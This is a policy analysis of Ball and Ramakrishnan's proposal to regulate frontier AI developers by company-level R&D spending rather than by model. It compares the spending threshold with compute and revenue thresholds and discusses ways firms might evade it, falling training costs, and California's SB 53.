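*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should apply to the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, rather than to particular models. Its illustrative threshold would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators could choose a different amount, or count only spending on computing.

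They think compute has become a worse guide since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. That model performs better when it has longer to reason, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics. They also list difficult questions about which compute to count. The Commission's guidelines settle several of these, for instance by excluding compute that helped only because humans learnt from an experiment. But the guidelines do not cover the case where an AI system learns from the experiment and designs a more efficient successor.

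Not all risks come from a single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice that an employee was sabotaging its security, or run hundreds of small models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where a failure in a company's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Medicines, by contrast, which regulators approve one at a time, do not usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory.

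Regulating the company also avoids arguments about when an altered model becomes a new one. The company could report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found in its models, and separately before any decision likely to increase the risk substantially. It would have less reason to avoid looking for those capabilities than under a capability test, because the law would already cover it.

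The spending threshold would cover the funded laboratory as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year, even if the laboratory had no revenue or product. This is a clear improvement on thresholds based on staff, turnover or revenue. It would rightly exclude the consortium, and it would cover the giant's laboratory if regulators counted its owner's spending. But it would miss the distiller and the modifier. It would also miss a company that made only protein models, because the suggested definition covers research aimed at a wide range of intellectual tasks.

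A company could try to avoid the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example through the common-control tests in banking law. Evasion should also be easy to notice, because they count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. It is harder to police a company that spreads its spending over time. The funded laboratory could spend $900 million in each of two years without crossing the threshold, and the chips for its training run would cost only about $224 million.

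A spending threshold also becomes less effective as training gets cheaper. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months and the price per chip-hour stays the same, work that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect their threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. That is reasonable if the aim is to watch those companies, but less so if it is to find every dangerous model.

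They accept that companies well behind the frontier might one day have models that could help many people make biological weapons. They think regulating the leading companies would still be necessary then, but might not be enough. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They admit they have no very good answer, but think such a world would justify heavy public investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

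A legislature could also combine the approaches by using a model's training compute to decide which companies the law covers, then regulating the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step. California adopted something similar less than three months later in SB 53, but its revenue test leaves the funded laboratory in the class with lighter obligations, which a spending test would not do.
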